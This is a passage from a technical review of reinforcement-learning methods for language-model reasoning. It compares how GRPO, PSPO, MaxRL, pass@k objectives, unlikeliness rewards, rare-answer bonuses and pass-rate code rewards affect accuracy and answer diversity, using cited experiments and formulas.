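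Much of the early gain in ordinary training may come from behaviours the model already has. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, used unlabelled outputs from the untrained Qwen3-0.6B to find a direction in its parameter space that strongly affects its behaviour. One shift in that direction, sized by comparison with a trained model, raised math accuracy by 13.8 points and made responses about four times as long. In 40 steps of GRPO training, changes along six such directions reproduced about 60% of the accuracy gain. Most of the rest came from other changes, which also made the model better at recovering from errors.

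### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

Many crossovers in published pass@k curves are less certain than they look. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined nine public models at their usual output limits and required statistical support for both a gain at small k and a loss at larger k. Only one model met this test, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. Output limits also distort the curves because they cut off base models' outputs more often. On the same 1,000 problems, one model showed no crossover with a limit of 8,000 tokens and a well-supported one with 32,000.

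Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the longer limit. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters did fall behind their base. One of them, ProRL, was 11.4 points ahead of its base at pass@1 but 2.1 points behind at pass@128, so longer training had not removed the loss. The results did not support a loss for the two models with 7 billion parameters.

The losses came from a few problems, and most other hard problems became easier. The base model had solved two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. Each of the two smaller models stopped solving 33 problems (3.1%) that it had occasionally solved before, and excluding these problems removed the crossover. On these problems, more than half of the responses gave the same wrong answer, and in half the cases this had already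 been the base model's most common mistake.

In Yang's runs from a single base model, GRPO cut the average number of distinct answers per problem from 18.2 to about 4. Yet with 4,096 attempts per problem, the trained models solved only 10 to 17 fewer of 3,000 problems than the base model, a gap within the margin of error. Supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions left about nine distinct answers per problem and raised the number of problems solved by 24 over the base model. Pass/fail training can therefore remove most of the variety in a model's answers while barely changing which problems it can eventually solve, because most of the discarded answers were wrong. The narrowing does harm when the model comes to favour a wrong answer.

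### Which errors GRPO removes

Fan measures how often this happens by splitting the error rate of a single sample into four layers. The split uses four accuracies, which for the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, are:

- 38.8% for one sample at temperature 1.0
- 51.5% for one sample at temperature 0.6
- 68.0% for a majority vote over 16 samples at temperature 0.6
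- 83.6% for pass@16 at temperature 0.6

Each layer is the gap between one accuracy and the next, and the last is the gap between pass@16 and 100%. The layers therefore add up to exactly the 61.2% error rate at temperature 1.0. Fan trained the model for 150 GRPO steps, with 32 problems per step and 8 rollouts each:

| Type of error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by lowering the temperature | 12.7% | 4.3% |
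| Removed by majority vote | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Correct answer sampled, but in the minority | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| Correct answer missing from all 16 samples | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| All errors | 61.2% | 48.6% |

Pass@1 at temperature 1.0 rose from 0.388 to 0.514, entirely because of the top two layers. A user could have removed many of the errors that training removed by lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote instead. At temperature 0.6, pass@1 rose only from 0.515 to 0.557, and majority-vote accuracy fell slightly, from 0.680 to 0.668.

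Pass@16 on MATH-500 stayed at 0.836, so this run doesn't show that the model lost the ability to produce correct answers there. Minority errors grew by the equivalent of six problems out of 500 in a single run, which could be noise. On a harder set of contest problems, pass@16 fell from 0.567 to 0.537. The measurements are better evidence that GRPO failed to help with minority answers than that it suppressed them.

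### The sharpening term in pass@1

To explain the pattern, Fan treats the model's distribution over final answers as a forecast of the correct answer $a^*$. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, is

$$\text{Brier} = 1 - \sum_a \big(q(a) - \mathbb{1}[a = a^*]\big)^2$$

where $\mathbb{1}[a = a^*]$ is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. In the sum, the correct answer contributes $(q(a^*) - 1)^2 = 1 - 2q(a^*) + q(a^*)^2$ and each wrong answer contributes $q(a)^2$. The score is therefore $2q(a^*) - \sum_a q(a)^2$. Since $q(a^*)$ is the problem's pass@1, rearranging gives

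$$\text{pass@1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Brier} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a q(a)^2$$

The sum $\sum_a q(a)^2$ is the probability that two independent samples give the same answer. It grows whenever the model concentrates on one answer, right or wrong. Fan calls this half of the identity the sharpening term.

Take a problem where the model gives the correct answer 15% of the time, a favourite wrong answer 50% of the time, and seven other wrong answers 5% each. Two samples agree with probability 0.0225 + 0.25 + 7 × 0.0025 = 0.29, and the Brier score is 0.30 − 0.29 = 0.01. Pass@1 is then 0.005 + 0.145 = 0.15, almost all of it from the sharpening term. The reward for each rollout splits in the same way, into $r - q(a)$ from the Brier score and $q(a)$ from the sharpening term:

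| Answer | Probability | Brier part | Sharpening part | Advantage, binary reward | Advantage, Brier part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.15 | +0.85 | +0.15 | +0.85 | +0.99 |
| Favourite wrong answer | 0.50 | −0.50 | +0.50 | −0.15 | −0.36 |
| Each other wrong answer | 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.09 |

The advantages here are rewards minus their average, without division by the standard deviation. The sharpening part of the binary reward favours the model's most likely answer, which is wrong, more than the correct one. But the binary reward as a whole gives that wrong answer a negative advantage, and training on this problem alone would eventually lead to the correct answer.

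Narrowing the range of answers does harm when the model can't tell problems apart. Suppose 70% of a group of similar-looking problems have answer A, and the other 30% contain a subtle condition that makes the answer B. A model that can't detect the condition gives the same distribution of answers to all of them. If it always answers A, pass@1 is 70%, the highest it can reach, but it never solves the other 30%, however many attempts it gets. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, pass@1 is 58%, but pass@16 is above 99%. It also keeps producing correct answers to the B problems, so it can still learn to recognize them.

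The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities, so it is highest for the 70/30 split. Fan proves that the sharpening term is the only quantity, up to a constant, that can be computed without the correct answer and subtracted from pass@1 to leave a strictly proper score. This account fits the wrong favourites that Yang observed, but Yang's observations don't establish that indistinguishable problems caused them.

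### Removing the term, then restoring it

Fan's correction, Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO), keeps the pass/fail grader and subtracts a penalty for common answers:

$$R_i = r_i - (1-\kappa)\,\hat q_i$$

Here $\hat q_i$ is the share of the other rollouts in the group that gave the same final answer as rollout $i$. For about the first 80% of training, $\kappa$ is 0, which removes the sharpening term. It then rises steadily to 1, which restores the ordinary binary reward so that the model concentrates probability on its best answers.

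Subtracting the group mean in the usual way would bring back part of the sharpening term, with a weight of $1/(G-1)$, or 14% for groups of eight. PSPO therefore rescales the two parts differently:

$$A_i = G\left[\frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{G-1} - (1-\kappa)\,\frac{\hat q_i - \text{mean}(\hat q)}{G-2}\right]$$

where each mean is over the whole group. PSPO also omits the division by the standard deviation, which would distort the score. It needs no extra rollouts, but the trainer must be able to tell when two answers are the same, which is harder for proofs or free text.

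Unlike the ordinary binary reward, PSPO usually provides a signal when every rollout fails. If 60% of responses give one wrong answer and eight other wrong answers appear in 5% each, the common answer gets −0.22 and the rare ones get +0.33. This moves the model away from its most common mistake but, like a novelty bonus, does not guide it towards the solution.

Fan tested PSPO only in simulation, using small artificial models with five candidate answers per problem. In the most favourable setting, the models learned to distinguish problems ten times more slowly than they learned shared preferences for certain answers. GRPO made 21% of the problems with minority answers practically unsolvable, while PSPO's first stage made none of them so. Pass@16 was 0.866 with GRPO, 0.978 with PSPO's first stage alone and 0.958 with both stages. Two-stage PSPO was slightly more accurate than GRPO at temperature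 0.6 (0.788 against 0.781) but less accurate at temperature 1.0 (0.754 against 0.769).

Much of the advantage disappeared when the artificial models learned to distinguish problems as fast as they learned shared preferences. When they couldn't learn to distinguish problems at all, the second stage undid most of the gain in pass@16. The value of PSPO therefore depends on which setting real language models resemble, and Fan leaves that question to later training runs.

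### How much is due to the binary reward?

Fan's identity describes pass@1, but the incentive to always give one answer comes from maximizing an average reward, whether pass/fail or graded. That average is the sum of each response's probability times its reward, so a policy maximizes it by always giving the response with the highest expected reward. If a wrong answer earned 0.5 in the example with answers A and B, always answering A would score 0.85 and the 70/30 split would score 0.79. Partial credit would reduce the incentive to drop B, but the best policy would still always answer A.

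In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) describe another effect of averaging. Raising the success rate on a hard problem from near zero to 10% adds as much to the average as raising it on an easy problem from 90% to 100%, and the second is usually easier for a language model. In their analysis, an objective based on the best of several attempts shifts effort towards harder problems, with both binary and continuous rewards.

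In one respect, a binary reward should preserve more variety than a graded one. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy that maximizes average reward minus the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

If training with a penalty reaches its ideal endpoint, a binary reward multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so common and rare correct solutions keep their original proportions. A graded reward with $\beta = 0.05$ would instead multiply the probability of a response scoring 1.0 by 7.4 times as much as that of one scoring 0.9. Many runs omit the penalty, and the crowding-out described earlier can then occur even among equally rewarded solutions.

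The clipping that GRPO normally applies to large updates also contributes to the narrowing. In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed limit clipped rare correct rollouts about as often as common ones, although the rare ones had larger advantages and needed a wider limit. With fixed limits, pass@256 on AIME 2024 collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Widening the limit for groups with few successes kept pass@256 higher under the same binary reward, so the clipping rule caused at least part of the narrowing in those runs.

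The binary reward itself contributes to the narrowing by penalizing a wrong answer the model favours no more per rollout than a rare mistake. A graded reward could distinguish them only if it scored the favoured answer lower. If that answer were a near-miss, partial credit would reinforce it. None of these experiments measures how much of the narrowing comes from this equal penalty. Measuring that would take matched runs that differ only in the reward, such as the comparisons of pass@k under binary and pass-rate rewards for code.

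## Can pass/fail rewards be reweighted to protect rare correct answers?

A pass/fail grader gives every correct answer a reward of 1, but the training algorithm can make some correct answers count more than others. Some algorithms give more weight to hard problems, where correct answers are rare. Others give extra credit to correct answers that solve a problem in a way the model seldom uses.

### A weight for each problem

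With a binary reward, the average reward on a problem is its success probability $p$, so ordinary training follows the gradient of $p$ averaged over problems. Many other algorithms follow the same gradient for each problem but multiply it by a weight that depends on $p$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_x\left[w(p)\,\nabla_\theta\, p\right]$$

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) derives this for any algorithm in which a rollout's advantage depends only on whether it is correct and how many of the other rollouts are correct. If $s$ of the others are correct, a correct rollout gets one advantage and a wrong rollout gets another, and $w(p)$ is the average gap between the two over the possible values of $s$. In RLOO the gap is always 1, so $w(p) = 1$.

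Each weight is the derivative of some function of $p$, and the algorithm maximizes the average of that function. In a large group, GRPO's advantage is $(r-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This division scales every rollout for the problem equally, so the weight is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That weight is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, so GRPO maximizes the average of that function instead of the average of $p$.

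GRPO's objective is not linear in the reward, which affects how to penalize drift from the starting model. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalization therefore distorts the objective. They apply the penalty to the advantages instead.

The derivative of pass@k, $1-(1-p)^k$, with respect to $p$ is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, note that $(1-p)^{k-1}$ is the chance that $k-1$ attempts all fail. An attempt can change the result of a set of $k$ only if all the others fail.

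Maximum likelihood, the usual objective in supervised learning, maximizes the average of $\log p$ and has weight $1/p$. Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning, or MaxRL, approximates it up to a chosen order $T$. The table gives each weight for a hard, a medium and an easy problem, with $k = T = 16$:

| Objective | Weight $w(p)$ | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward (RLOO) | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
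| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Pass@16 | $16(1-p)^{15}$ | 13.8 | 0.0005 | about 0 |
| MaxRL, order 16 | $(1-(1-p)^{16})/p$ | 14.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood | $1/p$ | 100 | 2 | 1 |

The ratios within a row matter more than the absolute weights, which a trainer can offset with the learning rate. The hard problem gets 5 times the medium problem's weight under GRPO, about 7 times under MaxRL and 50 times under maximum likelihood. Under pass@16 it gets about 28,000 times as much, because the medium problem has almost no weight.

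Hard problems need the extra weight because the gradient of $p$ contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is very small when successes are rare. Maximum likelihood multiplies this gradient by $1/p$, leaving a factor of $1-p$, which is close to 1 on a hard problem. For a problem with a 0.1% success rate, the factor is about 0.001 with expected reward, 0.03 with GRPO and 1 with maximum likelihood.

GRPO's weight also rises on easy problems. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, splits the advantage into $+\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct rollout and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. At a 99% success rate these are +0.1 and −9.9, so GRPO penalizes each rare failure heavily. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced MaxRL, conjectures that this rise contributes to drops in pass@k when a training set has many easy problems, but doesn't test this.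 Multiplying GRPO's advantages by the group's failure rate removes the rise and changes the three weights to about 10, 1 and 0.1. According to Thrampoulidis and colleagues, Kimi 1.5's developers achieved effectively the same thing by sampling harder prompts more often.

The GRPO row assumes a very large group. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an exact formula for smaller groups that contain both successes and failures. If we also count groups that give no signal because their rollouts all succeed or all fail, the average weight at $p = 0.01$ with 16 rollouts is only about 3.7. No rollout succeeds in 85% of groups, and a lone success among 16 gets an advantage of at most $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9.

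Davis and Recht doubt that any of these weights is generally best. A model with a success rate of 1 on every problem would maximize all the objectives at once. They compare the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for classifiers, where the better option varies by task, and see no reason to prefer any transformation over plain $p$. But training usually ends well before that point, and problems compete for the same parameters, so the weights can still affect which problems the model learns to solve.

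A weight $w(p)$ cannot protect a rare solution to a problem that the model already solves in a common way. Like GRPO's division by the standard deviation, it only changes how fast the common solution displaces the rare one.

### How MaxRL works

MaxRL starts from a standard expansion of the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

The term $(1-p)^k$ is one minus pass@k, so raising $\log p$ means raising the sum of pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3, and so on. MaxRL keeps the first $T$ terms of this sum. With $T = 1$ it is ordinary training on expected reward, and as $T$ grows it approaches maximum likelihood.

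MaxRL's weight follows from the same sum. Pass@k has weight $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, and dividing by $k$ leaves $(1-p)^{k-1}$. Adding these terms from $k = 1$ to $T$ gives $(1-(1-p)^T)/p$. The first term is always 1, so MaxRL never gives a problem less weight than ordinary training does. Pass@16 training gives less weight than ordinary training to any problem with a success rate above about 17%.

A trainer does not need to estimate each pass@k separately. Let $g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ for rollout $i$, and let $K$ of the $N$ rollouts be correct. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, and MaxRL then use these estimates:

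$$\hat g_{\text{REINFORCE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, g_i \qquad\qquad \hat g_{\text{MaxRL}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\, g_i$$

MaxRL divides by the number of correct rollouts instead of the number of all rollouts, and sets the gradient estimate to zero if none are correct. The expected value of $g$ over correct rollouts is $\nabla_\theta\, p / p$, the gradient of $\log p$. A group of $N$ rollouts contains at least one correct rollout with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The expected gradient estimate is the product of these two quantities, which is the MaxRL gradient of order $N$.

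The practical version also subtracts a baseline to reduce noise, which gives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{mean}(r)}$$

Dividing by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation changes one line of GRPO code. In a group of eight, a lone success then gets an advantage of +7 and each failure gets −1. With four successes, the advantages are +1 and −1. A lone success therefore counts seven times as much as a success in an evenly split group, compared with 2.65 times under standard GRPO.

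The practical version skips groups in which every rollout fails, which lowers the objective's order from $N$ to $N-1$. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the same result and stresses that the objective approaches $\log p$ only as groups grow. With 16 rollouts per group, the weight is 14.0 at a 1% success rate and 14.9 at 0.1%. Maximum likelihood would give a weight of 1,000 at the 0.1% rate.

Extra rollouts make the estimate less noisy in both RLOO and MaxRL. They leave RLOO's objective unchanged but add higher-order terms to MaxRL's. *SERA* (2026) builds on this by studying how to divide a fixed number of rollouts among prompts, since the division affects how much each prompt counts.

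### MaxRL against GRPO and RLOO

The first experiment in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* used image classification, where exact maximum likelihood is easy to compute. The team trained a standard classifier on ImageNet, with a reward of 1 for the right label. When the starting success rate was low, REINFORCE made no meaningful progress, even with very many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched exact maximum likelihood.

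The second used mazes, with a million for training and 256 for testing. The team trained a language model of 3 million parameters for 9,000 steps, using 4 to 128 rollouts per maze. At every number of attempts tested, MaxRL with 4 rollouts did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. After training with RLOO or GRPO, pass@k was almost the same as pass@1, so extra attempts hardly helped.

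In the third experiment, a model with 360 million parameters trained for up to 50 passes over a fixed set of grade-school math problems. RLOO and GRPO improved faster at first and reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them after about 30 and kept improving. Pass@k fell sharply with RLOO and GRPO, but with MaxRL it stayed above the untrained model's for much of the run.

The largest runs trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 math problems, using 16 rollouts per problem and 1,000 steps. On four benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO's pass@1. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, its pass@k was higher than both GRPO's and the untrained model's. GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same pass@k. During training, MaxRL also produced at least one correct rollout on a larger share of the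 problems.

These comparisons support MaxRL on small and medium-sized models. The later *ANCORA* (2026), which trains a model on problems it generates itself, uses the same division by the mean. Its early runs showed no large or consistent difference from GRPO's normalization, although they were not a controlled comparison. MaxRL's derivation assumes a binary reward and doesn't extend directly to graded rewards.

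### Training directly for pass@k

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, train a model on the metric that pass@k evaluations report. For a group of $n$ rollouts with $c$ correct, they replace the binary rewards with

$$r_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if rollout } i \text{ is correct} \\[2ex] \dfrac{k}{n}\,\rho(n-1,\,c,\,k-1) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $\rho(n, c, k)$ is the standard estimate of pass@k from $n$ samples with $c$ correct. A wrong rollout gets some reward for belonging to sets of $k$ rollouts that succeed because another member is correct. Every wrong rollout in the group gets the same amount, so this isn't partial credit for quality. As successes become common, the reward for a wrong rollout approaches the reward for a correct one, and the problem's effect on the model shrinks toward zero.

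The experiments use a baseline that simplifies the rule. For each set of $k$ rollouts that includes rollout $i$, it compares the best reward in the set with the best reward after removing rollout $i$. With binary rewards, a correct rollout then gets the fraction of all sets of $k$ in which it is the only success, and a wrong rollout gets 0. In a group of eight with $k = 4$, a lone success gets 0.5. If four rollouts succeed, each gets 0.057, and if six or more succeed, each gets 0. The method therefore creates additional zero-signal groups on easier problems, where the update is zero even though some rollouts pass and some fail.

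Walder and Karkhanis trained two models on MATH with 16 rollouts per problem and averaged the test results over three runs:

| Training objective | Gemma 2 9B, pass@1 | Gemma 2 9B, pass@16 | Llama 3.1 8B, pass@1 | Llama 3.1 8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 22.2% | 42.6% | 51.2% | 56.8% |
| Pass@2 | 21.5% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 58.7% |
| Pass@4 | 21.3% | 47.1% | 49.2% | 59.3% |
| Pass@8 | 20.7% | 48.4% | 48.6% | 61.9% |
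| Pass@1 with an entropy bonus | 20.9% | 44.0% | 48.5% | 58.2% |

Training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by 1.6 points on one model and 2.5 on the other, and raised pass@16 by 5.8 and 5.1 points. The entropy bonus, which rewards more random output, lowered pass@1 by about as much but raised pass@16 much less. The drop in pass@1 is consistent with how pass@8 training weights problems. It gives less weight than ordinary training to any problem with a success rate above about 26%, and such problems still have plenty of room to improve in pass@1.

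In one run, Walder and Karkhanis avoided a loss in pass@1 by training with $k = 8$ for 1,500 steps and then switching to $k = 1$. The final model matched ordinary training on pass@1 and outperformed it at every larger number of attempts. This resembles the two-stage schedule of Fan's PSPO.

There was no trade-off on a harder set of problems, the easy public part of ARC-AGI-1, which consists of puzzles about transforming coloured grids. With ordinary training, Gemma solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once before progress stopped, compared with 84% when trained for pass@8. Its pass@1 on held-out puzzles was 2% with ordinary training and 27% with pass@8 training. For Llama, the held-out figures were 3% and 30%.

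Walder and Karkhanis attribute the gain to better exploration. The weights alone only partly explain the gain, because pass@8 gives all very hard puzzles nearly the same weight of 8, which barely changes their relative importance. A more likely contributor is that pass@8 training soon gives little weight to puzzles the model has begun to solve, while ordinary training keeps concentrating on them. The two runs also used different baselines, which may account for some of the gap.

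### Extra credit for improbable proofs

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) studied which correct rollouts GRPO reinforces. The model wrote proofs in Lean, where a computer checks every step, so a wrong proof couldn't earn a reward by luck. GRPO improved pass@1 through pass@16, but when given hundreds of attempts, the model did worse than before training.

To find out why, He and colleagues took the rollouts for 800 training problems, ranked those in each group by their probability under the untrained model, and checked whether each correct proof had become more probable by the end of training. Training often raised the probability of the most probable correct proofs but almost never that of the least probable. They call this rank bias. The GRPO objective doesn't explicitly favour common proofs, so they suspect the bias comes from the way the optimizer changes the model's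 parameters.

Their remedy, the unlikeliness reward, gives less credit to correct proofs that the model was already likely to write:

$$r_i = R_i\left(1 - \beta\,\frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}\right)$$

$R_i$ is the usual binary reward, and the most probable proof in a group of $G$ sampled proofs has rank 0. With $\beta = 0.25$ and $G = 32$, a correct proof gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable in its group and 0.99 if it is the least probable. A wrong proof gets 0 however improbable it is. The trainer skips groups in which all proofs pass or all fail, so differences in probability alone never cause an update.

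The effect on advantages depends on how many rollouts succeed. If half the group is correct, every correct proof still gets a positive advantage, and the rare ones get a larger one. If 31 of 32 are correct, the most probable proof gets an advantage of about −0.5. Training then makes that proof less likely, even though it is correct, and shifts probability to others. Consistent with this, the number of distinct proofs per step fell early in the main run and later recovered, while in the other runs it kept falling.

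He and colleagues also found that updating the model more than once on each batch helped. GRPO's clipping stops a rollout from contributing once its probability has risen by a set proportion. Common proofs reach that limit first, so later updates act mostly on rare ones. Each extra update adds about 70 seconds to a step in which writing and checking proofs already takes about 120 seconds.

The team counted how many of 9,600 training theorems each version solved at least once during a single pass, with 32 attempts per theorem:

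| Method | Updates per batch | Drift penalty | Theorems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 7,707 |
| GRPO | 1 | 0.02 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 0.10 | 8,008 |
| GRPO | 3 | 0.10 | 8,006 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 0.10 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 0.10 | 8,065 |

The gain from 7,860 to 8,023 combines the effect of the reward with that of a higher penalty for drifting from the starting model. In a separate run, the higher penalty by itself prevented the loss at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement over the untrained model. The two versions with two updates per batch differ only in the reward, and the gap between them is 57 theorems, or 0.6% of the set.

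On held-out theorems, the unlikeliness reward substantially raised the success rate when the model had many attempts, but slightly lowered it when the model had only one or two (pass@1 and pass@2). In a larger run, the trained model solved 88.8% of the held-out theorems within 128 attempts, compared with 83.1% for the starting model and 87.5% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-trained version. On miniF2F, a public benchmark, DeepSeek's version did slightly better, at 51.2% to 50.6%. The proofs were short, at most 512 tokens, and He and colleagues leave open whether the method works for models that reason at length.

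### Bonuses for rarely seen answers

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, reward rare final answers instead of rare text. They started from the observation that, during training, models gave fewer distinct answers to problems they had never solved than the untrained model did with the same number of samples. GRPO gets no signal from groups in which every answer fails, so training on solved problems had evidently made the models less varied on unsolved ones too. The trained models eventually solved fewer of the training problems than the untrained model did with repeated sampling.

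Counting answers is practical because there are few of them. Even with a large number of samples, the untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average, although the reasoning behind them varied far more. The bonus for answer $a$ to problem $x$ is

$$b(x,a) = \min\left(1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right)$$

where $N(x,a)$ is how often the model has given that answer during training. The trainer multiplies the bonus by 0.1 or 0.2 and adds it to the GRPO advantage. Because this happens after normalization, the bonus stays small even when all the correctness rewards are equal. The bonus doesn't apply to the tokens of the final answer itself, so the model can't earn it just by learning to attach an odd answer to the same reasoning.

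In this simple form, the bonus helped models solve more of the training problems but did not consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that it sends the model back to wrong answers too often, since one try is enough to show that an answer is wrong. A second version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer gets a bonus until the model has given it four times and a penalty after that.

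A third version penalizes repeated answers within the group, without using history. The penalty on each rollout is $1/n$ for every other rollout with the same answer, where $n$ is the group size. Fan's PSPO uses almost the same penalty.

The team trained two models on two sets of problems, the MATH training set and a harder selection from the DAPO project. They tested on four math benchmarks and averaged over three runs. These are the scores at the end of training, with pass@1 first and pass@32 second:

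| Model and training set | GRPO | Bonus minus a constant | Penalty for repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 21.5% / 39.5% | 22.8% / 41.7% | 23.8% / 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DAPO | 19.6% / 36.2% | 24.2% / 39.3% | 22.7% / 41.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 38.1% / 59.3% | 39.1% / 57.8% | 38.2% / 61.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, DAPO | 39.9% / 58.0% | 41.9% / 58.9% | 41.2% / 59.4% |

The repetition penalty gave the highest pass@32 in all four settings, and neither method lowered pass@1. Some of the gaps are within the variation between runs, and the pass@32 advantage comes mostly from avoiding a late decline. At each method's best checkpoint, GRPO's pass@32 was within about half a point of the repetition penalty's in every setting, so stopping GRPO at the right time would have lost little variety.

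Like PSPO, these methods need a way to check whether two answers are the same. Song and colleagues restrict their claims to tasks with a manageable set of possible answers. For proofs and programs, the unlikeliness reward is easier to apply because it needs only the model's own probabilities.

### When every rollout fails

None of these methods gives the model information about which failures are closer to a solution. A larger $w(p)$ makes each success count for more but doesn't make the first one easier to find, and the unlikeliness reward also needs at least one success. Davis and Recht write that even sophisticated versions of policy gradient need some correct answers.

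Like other novelty bonuses, bonuses for rare answers still change the model after an all-fail group, by steering it away from answers it has already tried. When there are few plausible answers, this can amount to a search by elimination. Song and colleagues tested their bonuses with Llama on 996 problems that the model had failed in all 512 attempts before this training. The model solved more problems with the bonuses than with GRPO, but training on this set did not meaningfully improve results on the test benchmarks with any of the methods.

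## Does rewarding the share of tests passed produce better programs?

Contest problems usually come with dozens of tests, so a pass-rate reward can use these existing tests to rank failed programs. In direct comparisons, this extra signal has often helped early in training but has rarely led to better programs by the end.

### Mistral's unsuccessful attempt

While building its first reasoning models, the French company Mistral tried rewarding code in proportion to the share of tests it passed. Its report on the models, *Magistral* (2025), lists this among the approaches that did not work. Mistral's usual reward was binary. The grader ran every program in a group on the same 20 randomly chosen tests and gave 0.9 for passing all of them, on top of 0.1 for correct formatting.

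Mistral compared binary and proportional rewards by training a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps. Its training system discards groups of responses that all receive the same reward, and it discarded a third as much data with proportional reward. This made training faster, but the final model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. The model's responses also grew longer more slowly, which may have limited its score, since Mistral found elsewhere in its experiments that reward rose with the logarithm of response length.

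Mistral suggests, as an explanation, that partial rewards may give a "false signal" to incorrect solutions and be more sensitive to minor inconsistencies between implementations. It did not test this, and the 2% gap is small and comes from one comparison.

### A controlled comparison

Li and colleagues set out to isolate the reward. They trained on 3,521 problems from LiveCodeBench and LeetCodeDataset, a collection from the practice site LeetCode, and tested on 403 newer ones. Two of the three starting models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-4B, were reasoning models, and the third, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was not. All three trained with GRPO, and the first also trained with RLOO. Every run lasted 768 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem and the same settings for both rewards:

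| Model and algorithm | Binary, pass@1 | Pass-rate, pass@1 | Binary, pass@16 | Pass-rate, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

Binary reward and partial credit produced nearly the same pass@1 in three settings, and binary reward scored 2.2 points higher in the fourth. On pass@16, binary reward scored higher in all four settings, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. If partial credit had helped the model explore, the benefit should have appeared in pass@16.

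Whether pass-rate reward lowers pass@16 is less certain. In the main run (first row), the model solved 15 test problems within 16 attempts only after binary training, and 8 only after pass-rate training. If the two rewards were equally effective, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in five. Pass@16 was lower with pass-rate reward in all four settings, but these results are not independent because the settings share the same test problems.

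Under GRPO, the pass-rate reward had a clear lead early in training, but the lead then faded. Under RLOO, the early lead was much weaker. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies small differences between failed programs. If eight programs in a group of 16 pass 10% of the tests and the other eight pass 20%, GRPO gives the better eight an advantage of +1, the same as a correct program gets under binary reward when half the group is correct. RLOO gives them about +0.05.

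The model also learned to solve nearly the same problems with either reward. On the training set, the two versions in the main run agreed on 97% of problems, with both solving 2,650 and both failing 774. The pass-rate version solved only 45 of the 819 problems that the binary version failed, which is where partial credit should have helped most. The binary version solved 52 problems that the pass-rate version failed.

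### Harder tests and a later switch

Li and colleagues then tried two variants in the main setting. One gave harder tests more weight, judging difficulty by how often programs from three models passed each test. This approximated a method used for MiMo, a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, which had not published all the details. The variant reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16, no better than the plain pass rate.

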